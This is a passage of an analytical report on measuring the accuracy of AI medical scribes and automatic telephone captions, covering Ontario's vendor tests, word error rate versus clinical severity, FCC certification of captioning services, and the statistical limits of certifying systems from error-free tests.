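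Approval also affects how carefully doctors choose. The Healthy Debate opinion piece *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* (2026) points out that physicians were assured that approved scribes met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage". A doctor who read that would have had little reason to suspect that most approved vendors had submitted a note with the wrong drug.

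A communiqué from the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, is more optimistic. It calls the inaccuracies a manageable risk, provided that buyers are disciplined and humans review the notes. It also describes a national programme, based partly on Ontario's experience, to fund scribe licences for up to 10,000 primary care clinicians. The quality of Ontario's approval process therefore matters outside the province too.

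The Auditor General recommended looking at other jurisdictions and cited England, where, under guidance from April 2025, health organisations were to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. England may be a less clear model than this suggests, because The Next Web reports that the UK regulator has not classified scribes as medical devices and that its August 2026 guidance exempts systems that only transcribe. Vendors could avoid the device rules by describing their products as transcription-only.

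### What two consultations can establish

Two recordings were enough to show that serious errors extended beyond one or two bad products and to justify further testing before approval, especially as vendors had a strong incentive to submit good notes.

The audit's figures cannot establish an error rate. Scribes from 12 of 20 vendors named the wrong drug, but this does not mean that scribes do so in 60% of notes. Every vendor received the same recordings, so one difficult drug name could account for most of the 12, and with an easier name only two or three might have made the error. Testing more vendors would have given a better picture of the market, but only more recordings could show how scribes perform across different consultations.

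The test provides almost no information about any one vendor's error rate. If one of a vendor's two notes contained a certain error, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all its notes with that error runs from 1.3% to 98.7%. If neither note had the error, the upper 95% confidence bound is still 78%. These figures assume that the two recordings were a random sample of consultations, which they were not.

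The omission rate also depends on what the evaluator counts, and a headline could use any of three percentages. Seventeen vendors (85%) had an omission in at least one note and six (30%) had one in both, so 23 of the 40 notes (58%) had an omission.

Two recordings are also too few to test accuracy separately for conditions such as different accents, telephone calls or several people talking at once. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they control bias but did not require test results. The Oman Observer mentions a small 2024 study in which four transcription programs were all less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Healthwatch England heard from a patient with a communication disability whose notes did not match what they had meant to say.

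### A larger test and the effect of strictness

Fox and colleagues tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, which produced 565 notes. Most of the consultations were recordings from Britain and the United States, and the researchers wrote the rest. AI models searched the notes for possible errors and found 5,898 that seemed important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, with a third to break ties, and 618 remained. By this count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. Errors were concentrated in allergies and medication, invented patient identities, and physical examinations that never happened.

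The scribes had no access to patient records. Access might have prevented some of the invented names and dates. Excluding those two kinds of error, the rate was 24.8%. With all errors counted, the rate varied with the material, from 43.4% of notes on the British recordings to 28.3% on the American ones.

A physician on the team reviewed 21 of the surviving findings and upheld 20, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. The physician also reviewed nine of the rejected findings that the models had rated important, and judged all nine to be real errors. The count therefore leaves out some errors that a doctor would recognise.

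The reviewing model's results depended heavily on its instructions. Given the same evidence, the same model confirmed 9.3% of the possible errors in a sample under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes were counted as containing an error. A regulator who reads that a scribe makes errors in 5% of notes therefore needs to know who judged the notes and by what rule.

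The unit of measurement also matters, because a low error rate per sentence can mean a much higher rate per note, and doctors sign whole notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models and found that 1.47% contained hallucinations. If hallucinations occurred independently across sentences, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

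### Word error rate and clinical severity

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested whether WER can identify the transcription errors that matter to a doctor. Their preprint appeared in the proceedings of a workshop on spoken dialogue systems in February 2026. They used two sets of conversations:

- **Dora** consists of 21 calls in which an AI agent spoke to real patients after cataract surgery. Google's Chirp transcribed them.
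- **PriMock57** contains mock primary-care consultations, of which the study used 21. Deepgram's Nova-3 transcribed them.

Two clinicians compared what patients had said in 298 utterances with the recogniser's transcripts. They labelled each error by whether the transcript alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition: no change (0), a change with minimal clinical impact (1), or a change with significant clinical impact (2). They initially agreed on 79% of the labels. Most disagreements were about whether an error had no impact or a minimal one, and the clinicians resolved their differences through discussion.

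A doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing and swollen lips whether their throat was closing up. The patient said "Not throat", and the recogniser wrote "not so". The WER for the utterance was only 12%, but the clinicians labelled the error significant, because a closing throat can be a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction and the transcript no longer showed that the patient had denied this symptom. Another patient, asked about nausea, said they had "been feeling fine", which the recogniser transcribed as "it's sitting fine". The WER for that utterance was 33%, but the error had no clinical impact.

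Ellis and colleagues compared WER with the labels over the whole sample using Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. A value of 1 means that utterances with a higher WER always have a more serious label, and 0 means no tendency either way. The table omits minus signs, which appear only because some measures give higher scores to better transcripts.

| Measure | What it compares | Strength of correlation (τ) |
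|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Matching sequences of up to four words | 0.13 |
| WER | Words | 0.21 |
| Character error rate | Letters | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | Meaning, word by word | 0.23 |
| BLEURT | Quality, learned from human ratings | 0.37 |
| Best inference model | Whether each text implies the other | 0.42 |

Measures of meaning generally did better than WER, but even the best of them was far from reproducing the clinicians' ranking.

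The sample probably makes WER look worse than it would in ordinary use. The researchers left out perfect transcripts, where a WER of zero correctly predicts no harm, and added utterances with many errors, so the average WER was about 50%. The study therefore shows that WER is poor at separating dangerous errors from harmless ones. This is consistent with Alsayegh and Masood's finding that WER tracks meaning fairly well in aggregate, because a service that makes fewer errors overall will usually make fewer dangerous ones too.

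### A language model as the judge of severity

Doctors don't have time to label every error, so Ellis and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro do it. A program repeatedly tested and rewrote the model's instructions, using 218 of the labelled examples for training and 30 for validation. The program penalised the model most heavily for classing a significant error as harmless. The model's labels matched the final labels on 90% of the remaining 50 examples (95% confidence interval 82 to 96%). The two clinicians' original labels matched the final ones in 94% and 80% of cases.

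This is a good result for a task on which doctors themselves disagree, but the evidence is limited:

- The final labels came from the same two clinicians, so the comparison cannot show whether other doctors would agree with them. Both were ophthalmologists, although more than half of the utterances came from primary care.
- Fifty examples are too few to measure how often the model misses a significant error, especially as most examples had no clinical impact.
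- Gemini also drafted the reference transcripts for the cataract calls. Human annotators corrected the drafts, but an error that they overlooked could affect both the reference and the judgement.
- Several of the researchers work for Ufonia, the company that runs the cataract calls.

The labels also apply to transcripts, not finished notes. A language model may use context to correct "not so" when it drafts a note, or it may turn the phrase into a definite statement about the throat. A severity score for a scribe would have to compare the note with the conversation.

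### Whether clinicians catch the remaining errors

Health authorities rely on clinicians to correct AI scribes' errors. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes users accountable for accuracy and tells them to check the notes every time. OntarioMD issued guidelines on reviewing notes, but Ontario did not require scribes to make doctors confirm they had reviewed them.

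Some evidence suggests that physician review can catch errors in AI-written notes. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians checked notes written by g-AMIE, an AI that interviewed actors playing patients. They often edited the notes and consistently corrected invented statements. However, an independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits. The experiment also differs from a busy clinic, where a doctor may have several notes to sign before the next patient.

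In a pilot that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians evaluated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. Doctors can therefore find omissions when asked to look, but in routine use they may look less carefully, particularly if most drafts are good. Physicians in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) said the notes generally needed little editing, yet missing or incomplete symptoms were a frequent problem.

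Omissions, the most widespread error in the Ontario test, are probably the hardest to catch, because the doctor has to remember what is missing.

Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without assistance found errors in 6.2%. These percentages alone don't show whether the clinicians missed most of the errors or the program flagged details that no doctor would care about.

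Errors can stay in a medical record even after someone notices them. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records*, a Substack post by rationals, describes a healthy man in London who was invited to diabetic eye screening in 2025. An AI summary in his record falsely listed diabetes and heart disease. According to the NHS, a member of staff had noticed errors in the draft but was distracted and saved the original version by mistake. The tool summarised documents instead of conversations, but it also relied on a person to check its drafts.

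None of these studies measures what share of a scribe's errors clinicians correct in everyday practice. Researchers have compared drafts with signed notes, as in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), but to calculate that share they would also need to count the errors left in the signed notes, because a doctor can change half the sentences for style and still miss a wrong drug.

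The number of faulty notes that enter the records depends heavily on the share of faulty drafts that doctors fully correct. Suppose a doctor sees 25 patients a day and 31.3% of the drafts contain an error, as in the test by Fox and colleagues, which makes about eight faulty drafts a day. If the doctor fully corrects 90% of them, about four faulty notes still enter the records in a five-day week. If the doctor fully corrects 50%, about 20 do.

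The Auditor General recommended that AI scribes require doctors to confirm they have reviewed each note, and Supply Ontario agreed to study whether this is feasible. Recording that a doctor clicked a button would help with accountability but would not show how carefully they read the note. A health service could measure that by planting known errors in draft notes from simulated consultations and counting how many the doctors leave in.

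## Automatic captions for telephone calls in the United States

In the United States, people with hearing loss can use a captioned telephone service, which displays what the other party says while the user listens with whatever hearing they have. Users need the captions for exactly the words they did not hear, so they have less to check them against than a doctor, who can compare an AI scribe's note with their memory of the consultation. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telecommunications regulator, certifies the providers, and a fund financed by telephone companies pays them by the minute.

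### How the FCC came to allow fully automatic captions

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 created a national programme of relay services for people with hearing or speech disabilities. The law requires these services to be "functionally equivalent" to ordinary voice calls, and FCC rules set minimum standards for meeting that requirement. Some of these are numerical, such as answering 85% of calls within ten seconds. The rules set no numerical standard for accuracy, but they require captions to be "verbatim" and their typing, grammar and spelling to be "competent".

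Until 2018, a human captioner took part in every captioned call. In June of that year, the FCC ruled that a provider could use speech recognition alone if its service met the minimum standards. The FCC called automatic captions "a viable alternative" to human captioners because of their greater accuracy and their advantages in speed and privacy (quoted in a later FCC certification order, *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services*, 2021).

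That finding was based on tests by MITRE, a research organisation that also runs the FCC's National Test Lab. Three organisations of deaf and hard-of-hearing people later called this evidence "a single, flawed MITRE study". They also objected that the FCC had issued a declaratory ruling when it should have proposed a rule and invited comments. The Samuelson-Glushko Technology Law & Policy Clinic at the University of Colorado's law school filed these objections on their behalf in *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations* (2024).

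The FCC rejected the argument that it needed further study before certifying anyone. Each applicant had to show that its own system met the standards, and the FCC could certify an applicant conditionally while observing its service in operation. Testing each product separately was sensible, since one recogniser's results are weak evidence of how another will perform. But without a maximum error rate, the FCC had no fixed level against which to judge the results.

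### What the FCC accepted as evidence

The FCC conditionally certified three fully automatic services in 2020 and a fourth, from ClearCaptions, in April 2021. ClearCaptions already employed human captioners, who used a form of speech recognition. It planned to use automatic captions first for calls that came in when all its captioners were busy, and later for more calls.

For accuracy, the FCC relied on three sets of tests:

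- **The National Test Lab** ran several kinds of test call. ClearCaptions' median word error rate (WER) ranged from 3.5% to 14.8%, depending on the kind of call. The corresponding averages for providers with human captioners ranged from 8.9% to 19.5%.
- **ClearCaptions** made 600 test calls from ten scripts, half with automatic captions and half with its human captioners. Automatic captions had the higher mean accuracy on nine of the ten scripts.
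- **Cositics**, a consulting firm that ClearCaptions hired, counted errors that changed the meaning of a sentence, which it called errors in "vital details".

| Cositics' measure (averages) | ClearCaptions, automatic | Industry, human captioners |
|---|---|---|
| Vital details missing | 0.32 | 1.69 |
| Vital details changed | 2.69 | 3.56 |
| All words missing | 0.51 | 2.82 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.3% | 97.5% |

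Consumer groups had asked the FCC not to rely on word error rate alone. The FCC considered the Cositics test enough to address this concern, and concluded that ClearCaptions' accuracy claims were "supported by the results of accuracy testing by multiple organizations using two different methodologies".

This evidence is better than what Ontario had for its AI scribes. It includes tests by an independent laboratory, a comparison with the existing service and a measure of severity, and all three favour automatic captions. They were also faster, with median delays of 2.8 to 6.1 seconds in the laboratory, compared with 5.2 to 17.8 seconds for human captioners.

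In the Cositics figures, 89% of automatic captions' errors in vital details were changes and the rest were omissions. For human captioners, 68% were changes. An omission can leave a sentence that no longer makes sense, which prompts the reader to ask, while a substituted word is more likely to read normally. Automatic captions still had fewer vital errors of both kinds, so this difference reduces their advantage but doesn't reverse it.

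The tests provide much less evidence about concentrated failures. ClearCaptions ran each script 30 times with each method, so its 600 calls covered only ten conversations. Repeating a conversation shows how consistently a service captions it, but not how well it captions other speakers or topics. ClearCaptions designed the scripts to resemble more than 80% of its users' calls, which leaves up to a fifth of calls unlike any in the test. The scripts included four accents, static and background noise, but the order gives no separate results for them.

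The laboratory's results do vary by kind of call, and the order compares ClearCaptions' range with those of the three earlier applicants:

| Service | Lowest WER for any kind of call | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| MachineGenius (2020) | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Clarity (2020) | 6.3% | 35.9% |
| InnoCaption (2020) | 4.2% | 12.0% |
| ClearCaptions (2021) | 3.5% | 14.8% |

Clarity got more than a third of the words wrong on one kind of call and still received certification. The order gives only the two ends of each range, so callers cannot tell which calls to avoid. ClearCaptions' figures are also medians, which hide the worst calls. If a service captioned 51 of 100 calls with a word error rate of 3.5% or less and failed completely on the other 49, its median would still be no more than 3.5%.

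ClearCaptions' own test for when to rely more on automatic captions has the same weakness. The company would consider them equal to human captions once they had a more than 50% chance of giving a better experience on each call. This doesn't measure how much worse automatic captions are on the other calls. A system that was slightly better on 51% of calls and unusable on the other 49% would pass.

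Conditional certification was supposed to fill the gaps with evidence from real calls. ClearCaptions had to file quarterly reports of complaints, and the FCC could request more test results or visit without notice. Complaints help detect garbled captions and lost service but are a poor way to detect plausible errors. A user who reads the wrong appointment time has no reason to complain until they arrive at the wrong time, and may then blame the person who told them the time.

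### The 2020 proposal for an accuracy standard

In September 2020, before it certified ClearCaptions, the FCC proposed adding accuracy and delay to the minimum standards. The FCC's *Captioned Telephone Services Quality Metrics* (2021) defines word error rate (WER) in the usual way and adds that testers should score only the captions as they appear within the permitted delay, so later corrections would not count.

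The proposal set no maximum WER and left open whether the limit should reflect what users need for a natural conversation or, to get a standard sooner, what providers already achieved. A limit based on current performance would identify providers that fall behind the rest but would not show that any of them offers functional equivalence. If all providers failed on the same accents, their average performance would include that failure and the limit would allow it.

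The FCC also asked whether to count only "major" errors, which alter, obscure or reverse the meaning, or to also count minor errors at a lower weight. It worried about the cost of classifying errors and about disputes over which ones were major. One option for a failing service was to retest it every week and withhold payment until it passed.

Some of the proposed test guidelines would have helped with concentrated failures. Test calls would cover the accents, dialects, static and background noise users were likely to encounter, and the FCC asked whether poor audio needed its own limit. It also tentatively concluded that providers should not measure their own accuracy. But combining the results for many accents into one WER would still give little weight to the rare ones.

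### The distribution of errors

In May 2024, accessibility organisations petitioned the FCC to let every user of captioned telephone services choose a human captioner at the start of a call or switch to one during it. They also wanted the FCC to finish its work on quality standards and to stop certifying fully automatic services until it had made such a rule.

In their reply to the providers' comments in September, the organisations write, "What matters is not just the average error rate, but the distribution of errors". They argue that recognisers do badly on speech that differs from standard American English because such speech is scarce in the training data. This particularly affects members of ethnic minorities and people with various medical conditions. The organisations add that these groups are also more likely to live and work in noisy places, which makes recognition harder still.

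In a captioned call, one person relies on the captions, but their accuracy depends on how well the recogniser understands the other person. A woman with hearing loss whose husband's speech was impaired by a stroke may get excellent captions when her bank calls and useless ones when he does. If she talks to the bank more often, the average accuracy of her captions could still look good. Errors can therefore be concentrated in calls with particular people, and a test that groups results only by user would miss this.

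ClearCaptions, a caption provider, told the FCC that 89% of the automatically captioned calls it evaluated in June 2021 "had an accuracy of 95%", according to the Samuelson-Glushko Technology Law & Policy Clinic. This presumably means at least 95%, so the other 11% were less accurate than that. Another provider, Nagish, reported an average accuracy of 95% in laboratory tests, but that average doesn't show how many calls fell below 95%.

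ClearCaptions' figure still doesn't show how inaccurate the captions were on the other 11% of calls. Suppose the successful calls had an average accuracy of 97%. The claim would hold if the other calls averaged 94%, in which case the average over all calls would be 96.7% and few users would notice the difference. It would also hold if the other calls averaged only 40%, in which case the overall average would be 90.7% and one call in nine would be nearly impossible to follow.

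The figure also does not show who received the bad captions. If they were spread at random, a user who made ten calls a month would have a 69% chance of at least one call below the threshold. If the same people received all of them, one user in nine would have poor captions on every call and the others would never have any. Occasional failures might justify an emergency switch to a human captioner, but a user whose captions are always poor needs one on every call.

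Captions that reach the threshold can still contain serious errors. At 95% accuracy, a 1,000-word conversation has about 50 errors, and one of them could be in the dose of a drug. The figure dates from 2021, so current recognisers may do better, but ClearCaptions was still using it in 2024.

ClearCaptions wrote that speech recognition alone was "not ready for the complexity of all IP CTS calls" (IP CTS is the official abbreviation for internet-based captioned calls), and that calls with accents, dialects, noise or non-standard speech should go to human captioners. The provider and its critics therefore agreed that failures were concentrated in certain kinds of calls, and roughly on which kinds, but they disagreed about who should decide when to switch to a human captioner.

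### The providers' replies

Some providers argued that users can already choose a company that offers human captioners. The organisations replied that nobody can change companies in the middle of a call. People in prisons and emergency shelters may also have to use whichever provider the institution has chosen. Competition works slowly at best, because users have to experience failures before they look for another provider, and no published figures show which one would caption their family's accents more accurately.

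ClearCaptions preferred automatic switching. Its software transfers a call to a human captioner when it predicts that speech recognition will do badly. The company argued that users may not know which method would be more accurate, and that having to choose might confuse some of them, especially older people. The organisations called it offensive to suggest that users could not decide for themselves, and pointed out that users are the ones who see the unreadable captions.

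Automatic switching and a user-operated button catch different failures. Users can recognise gibberish immediately, even if the software assigns it high confidence, but they cannot see that "fifteen" should have been "fifty". Software that detects static might transfer the call before that error occurs. Neither method reliably catches a plausible wrong word when the audio is clear. ClearCaptions could switch calls automatically and also give users a button, so its argument for automatic switching is a weak argument against the petition.

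Cost is a stronger objection. Nagish argued that every provider would have to set up call centres and train captioners, which would be a large fixed expense for a company that has neither. The organisations expect such companies to buy the service from others, and quote CaptionCall's offer to explore selling human captioning wholesale. CaptionCall, Hamilton Relay and the affiliated companies Ultratec and CapTel all supported letting users switch. CaptionCall, at least, could gain customers from the rule, so its cost estimates should be checked, though this interest does not make its support wrong.

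The providers can also point out that human captioners make errors. In the laboratory tests for ClearCaptions' certification, human captioners had higher word error rates and longer delays than automatic captions, and in the Cositics test they lost more vital details. If a rule moved calls from automatic to human captions at random, average accuracy would probably fall.

The petition, however, would move calls in which speech recognition has already failed, so the relevant comparison is between human and automatic captions on the same difficult speech. An average over all calls does not provide that comparison. ClearCaptions' internal test put the chance that automatic captions would be more accurate on any one call at 73.65%, which suggests that human captioners would do at least as well on about a quarter of calls. If users or software could identify those calls, a mixed service would be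 more accurate than either method alone.

Better data on this are hard to collect because FCC rules forbid providers from retaining the content of calls. The organisations suggest that letting users switch to a human captioner would provide data, since providers could examine the conditions in which users switch. A log of switches would reveal failures that users noticed, such as noise or garbled speech, but would miss most errors that look plausible.

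### Why the working group kept WER

In February 2023, MITRE convened a working group that included advocates for deaf people, academics and the main providers to find better ways of measuring caption quality. *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (MITRE, June 2024), the group's final report, notes that nobody was measuring captioned telephone services against any standard for accuracy or delay, 20 years after captioned telephony began in the United States.

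The group recommended WER "until better alternatives are identified". WER is easy to explain and gives unambiguous results, but the group knew that it ignores how serious each error is. In the group's example, "I am not allergic to penicillin", omitting "not" counts the same as omitting "am".

According to MITRE, averaging over a large test set partly mitigates this defect. That is true if serious errors make up about the same share of all errors in every service, because the service with fewer errors will then also have fewer serious ones. But if an unusually large share of one service's errors are plausible substitutions, a larger test set would only measure its misleadingly low WER more precisely.

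The scoring rules also hide some important errors. A telephone number counts as one word, so a wrong digit counts no more than a missing "the". Reasonable phonetic spellings of names count as correct, which is fair in conversation, where "Sara" for "Sarah" does no harm. An appendix repeats a 2008 finding that WER is a good enough substitute for the error rate on keywords when errors are below about 25%. That finding is hard to reconcile with the tests by Haubert Klering and colleagues, in which Whisper did far worse on specialised terms than on other words.

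The group set out six criteria for a measure that could replace WER:

1. It should match people's perception of quality better than WER does.
2. It should give the same score when testers repeat it on identical captions.
3. Its scores should not depend on the topic, the type of captioning or the complexity of the conversation.
4. It should be affordable for hundreds of samples.
5. Scores from different years should be comparable (optional).
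6. Ordinary people should be able to understand it (optional).

The first criterion requires a new measure's score, "averaged over the set of test material", to be more meaningful than WER, so judging individual words better is not enough. A measure that meets this criterion would reflect total harm better, but it would still combine the calls into one number. If most of the harm fell on calls from people who have had a stroke, the score would rise somewhat without showing why.

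The third criterion also needs care. The group gives the example of a measure that scores medical conversations lower because it penalises errors in long words more heavily. That would be a fault in the measure. But recognisers do make more errors on drug names, and a good measure should give medical calls a lower score when their captions are worse.

The recommended test method does more to reveal concentrated failures than the criteria do. Test calls should match the mix of real calls, except that emergency calls should have a larger share because they matter more. For example, if 75% of real calls are residential, 75% of test calls should be too. The speakers should include elderly people, children under eight and people with deaf accents. Testers should publish confidence intervals and let providers challenge the results.

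However, the group suggested publishing each provider's mean scores and their variability, not separate scores for those groups of speakers. A tester who had recorded people with deaf accents could calculate a separate score for them from the same data. That score might be imprecise, since a realistic mix contains few such calls, but even a rough score could reveal a large problem to users.

### Counting errors by whether the user can see them

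The main severity-based alternative that the group considered is VIME, which stands for visible, invisible, minor and essential errors:

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Confuses the reader in a way that draws attention to the captions | "Your appointment is on chews they" |
| Invisible | Changes the meaning but reads normally and fits the conversation | "I am allergic to penicillin", without the "not" |
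| Minor | One isolated wrong word that neither changes the meaning nor causes undue confusion | "I'll call you the tomorrow" |
| Essential | Replaces a name, date, amount or similar detail with another plausible one | "Tuesday the 15th" for "Tuesday the 16th" |

The first, third and fourth examples are illustrations, and the second comes from the group's report.

This classification suits telephone calls because the people on them can ask each other questions. A user can usually resolve a visible error by asking the other person to repeat what they said, but has no reason to ask about an invisible one. Errors that are both invisible and essential are therefore usually unrecoverable, although a user may occasionally catch one by ear.

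VIME does not include weights for the error types, and the choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose two services each caption 1,000 words. The first makes 40 minor errors and two essential ones, and the second makes 20 minor errors and ten essential ones. If each error affects one word, their WERs are 4.2% and 3.0%, so the second ranks higher. If an essential error counts as much as five minor ones, the totals are 50 and 70, and the first ranks higher. The two services tie when an essential error counts as much as 2.5 minor ones.

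Another drawback MITRE lists is that people have to classify the errors and may disagree. Requiring agreement on every error is probably too strict, since the clinicians who graded transcripts for Ellis and colleagues disagreed mostly about whether an error had no effect or a minimal one. A regulator could start with essential errors, because a wrong date or amount is fairly easy to identify. It would still have to report them by type of speaker, because a weighted total can hide concentrated failures just as WER does.

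The group also looked at ACE, a program that scores each error by how predictable the word was and how far the caption departs from the word's meaning. In one study, ACE predicted deaf and hard-of-hearing people's ratings of captions better than WER did. Other early research found that ACE and WER were closely correlated, so the group asked for more research.

### The dissent within the working group

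The Global Alliance of Speech-to-Text Captioning, one of the members, attached a statement saying that scores "cannot be based on WER alone". It argued that leaving out one "not" could be catastrophic, that an unformatted string of digits can confuse a reader even if every digit is right, and that the lowest accuracy providers can achieve should not become the minimum requirement.

Eight members approved the statement, and six of them had also supported the recommendation to use WER, which they accepted as one measure among several. The eight included representatives of ClearCaptions and InnoCaption, two companies that the FCC had certified partly because of their WERs, so the objection did not come only from critics of automatic captions.

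The members unanimously agreed that the caption quality needed for functional equivalence "may not be achievable today" by any measure. They advised the FCC to distinguish what is feasible from what the law aims for, and to keep narrowing the gap. They admitted that they had not surveyed a large sample of users and called this a significant weakness. Without such a survey, nobody can say what error rate would make a captioned call equivalent to an ordinary one.

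### What the FCC decided in 2025 and 2026

In July 2024, the FCC had moved some way towards the organisations' position on human captioners. *TRS Fund Support for Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024) introduced separate payment formulas for human-assisted and fully automatic captions, to give providers a reason to support both. It acknowledged that human captioners might be essential for "a substantial portion" of calls. By January 2026, the fund was paying $1.40 a minute for captions with human help, plus a possible supplement, and $1.05 for automatic ones. The higher rate makes it easier for providers to keep offering human captioning, but doesn't entitle callers to it.

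In January 2026, the FCC proposed changes to other relay services. The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026) still describes accuracy standards for captioned calls as a 2020 proposal, and mentions the 2024 petition without reporting a decision. It also states that automatic captions often approach or surpass human accuracy, citing tests in which they generally matched or beat providers' "aggregate" results. This may well be true in aggregate, but the petition concerns calls that aggregate results hide.

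The proposal did raise both issues for IP Relay, a service in which the user types and reads instead of speaking and listening. The FCC had already certified two fully automatic IP Relay services in late 2024. It sought public comment on whether automatic IP Relay needs measurable quality standards, and whether every provider should have to offer human help. These questions did not cover captioned telephone calls.

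ClearCaptions received full certification in 2023 but needed a new one after a change of ownership. The FCC granted it in March 2026, covering both human and automatic captions until March 2031. The FCC's *Grant of Certification for ClearCaptions, LLC* (2026) cites the company's application, annual reports and complaint procedures, but no accuracy results. The 2021 order included error rates for different kinds of call. Without such figures in the 2026 notice, the public cannot use it to judge whether captions have improved for callers who used to get poor results.

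The FCC also extended two conditional certifications. *Extension of Conditional Certification of Rogervoice SAS* (2026) gives that company until January 2027, and *Extension of Conditional Certification of Global Caption, Inc* (2026) allows Global Caption to continue captioning calls in prisons until June 2027. The accessibility organisations say that some users, including prisoners, may have no choice of provider. Prisoners without a choice could not switch services if the captions failed on the speech of the people they call.

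## The statistical argument from error-free tests to certification

An authority that certifies a speech or language system wants to state a maximum failure rate, such as one seriously wrong transcript in 10,000. The classical method is to run many tests, find no failures, and calculate the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced that result. The calculation is valid if the tests reflect actual use, the tests are independent of each other, the judge recognises every failure, and the system stays the same afterwards. Learned speech and language systems often violate all four conditions.

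### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p, and the result of one test has no bearing on the next. One test then passes with probability 1 − p, and n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To get the 95% upper confidence bound, the tester looks for the failure rate at which n passes in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

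p ≈ 3 / n

At any higher failure rate, the tester would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The approximation is poor for very small n, so the exact equation is needed for tests such as Ontario's, which used two medical notes per vendor.

| Claim | Tests needed, all error-free | Audio, at ten seconds per test |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 100 | 300 | 50 minutes |
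| At most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 hours |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 83 hours |
| At most 1 in a million | 3 million | 347 days |
| At most 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 950 years |

A claim can still be supported after a failure, but it takes more tests. For a claim of 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 47,000 tests in total if one fails and about 63,000 if two fail. A system that only just meets the claim has a 95% chance of at least one failure in the 30,000 tests of the error-free test. A system ten times better, with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, still has a 26% chance.

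Published tests of language systems are much too small for such claims. In the comparison of text normalisers by Zhang, Bartley and colleagues, GPT-4 made nine unrecoverable errors in 7,551 sentences and the rule-based Kestrel made one. The upper bounds on their rates of unrecoverable error are about 1 in 480 sentences for GPT-4 and 1 in 1,600 for Kestrel.

### The limits found in 1993

Two 1993 papers showed that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined software on which lives depend, such as aircraft controls. At NASA, where Butler and Finelli worked, a typical requirement might be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years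 with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that its developers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, independently of each other, two would fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But separately written programs do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. They add that nobody could test for independence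 at very low failure rates, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

Running several speech recognisers and comparing their transcripts has the same weakness. In the audiobook test by Borodin and colleagues, 46% of the words that OWSM missed were also missed by both of the other two recognisers. If the recognisers had failed independently, and the other two had each missed as many as 10% of all words, both would have missed only 1% of the words that OWSM missed.

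Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, attribute such joint failures to difficult inputs, because an input on which one version fails is probably hard for the others too. They reach the same overall conclusion as Butler and Finelli by a different calculation. If an assessor with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for t hours without failure, the assessor should give it a probability of one half of running without failure for at least another t hours. Even odds on a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of testing, or strong prior confidence in the program, which would itself need justification.

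Other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, adds some confidence but leaves a gap of several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even if a program were that reliable, nobody would know it until the program had been in use for a very long time, and that better statistical methods cannot help because the evidence is missing.

Few buyers of speech systems ask for a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Most of these systems fail often enough for testers to observe the failures, so the 1993 results do not rule out useful claims about their reliability. The four premises are a more immediate problem than those results.

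### A known operational profile

The tests must contain each kind of input in the same proportion as actual use, so the tester has to know the operational profile. Suppose a dictation service passes 30,000 tests drawn at random from its current use, and 0.1% of them, about 30, are whispered messages. The exact equation for 30 passes gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate for whispered messages. That rate is compatible with the overall claim of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%), because whispered messages at 0.1% of use would add only 0.0095 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

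Suppose the service becomes popular in open-plan offices, and whispered messages rise to 5% of use. If they do fail 9.5% of the time and everything else works perfectly, the overall failure rate is 5% × 9.5% = 0.475%. That is more than 47 times the certified bound of 0.01%, although the system has not changed and the original calculation was correct.

A tester who had thought of whispering could have reduced this risk with few extra tests. If 150 whispered tests produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for whispers would fall to 2%. At 5% of use, whispers would then add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Kinds of input that nobody thinks of are a harder problem. One that makes up 1 in 30,000 messages has a 37% chance of being absent from 30,000 tests, and a test without such inputs sets no limit on how often the system fails on them.

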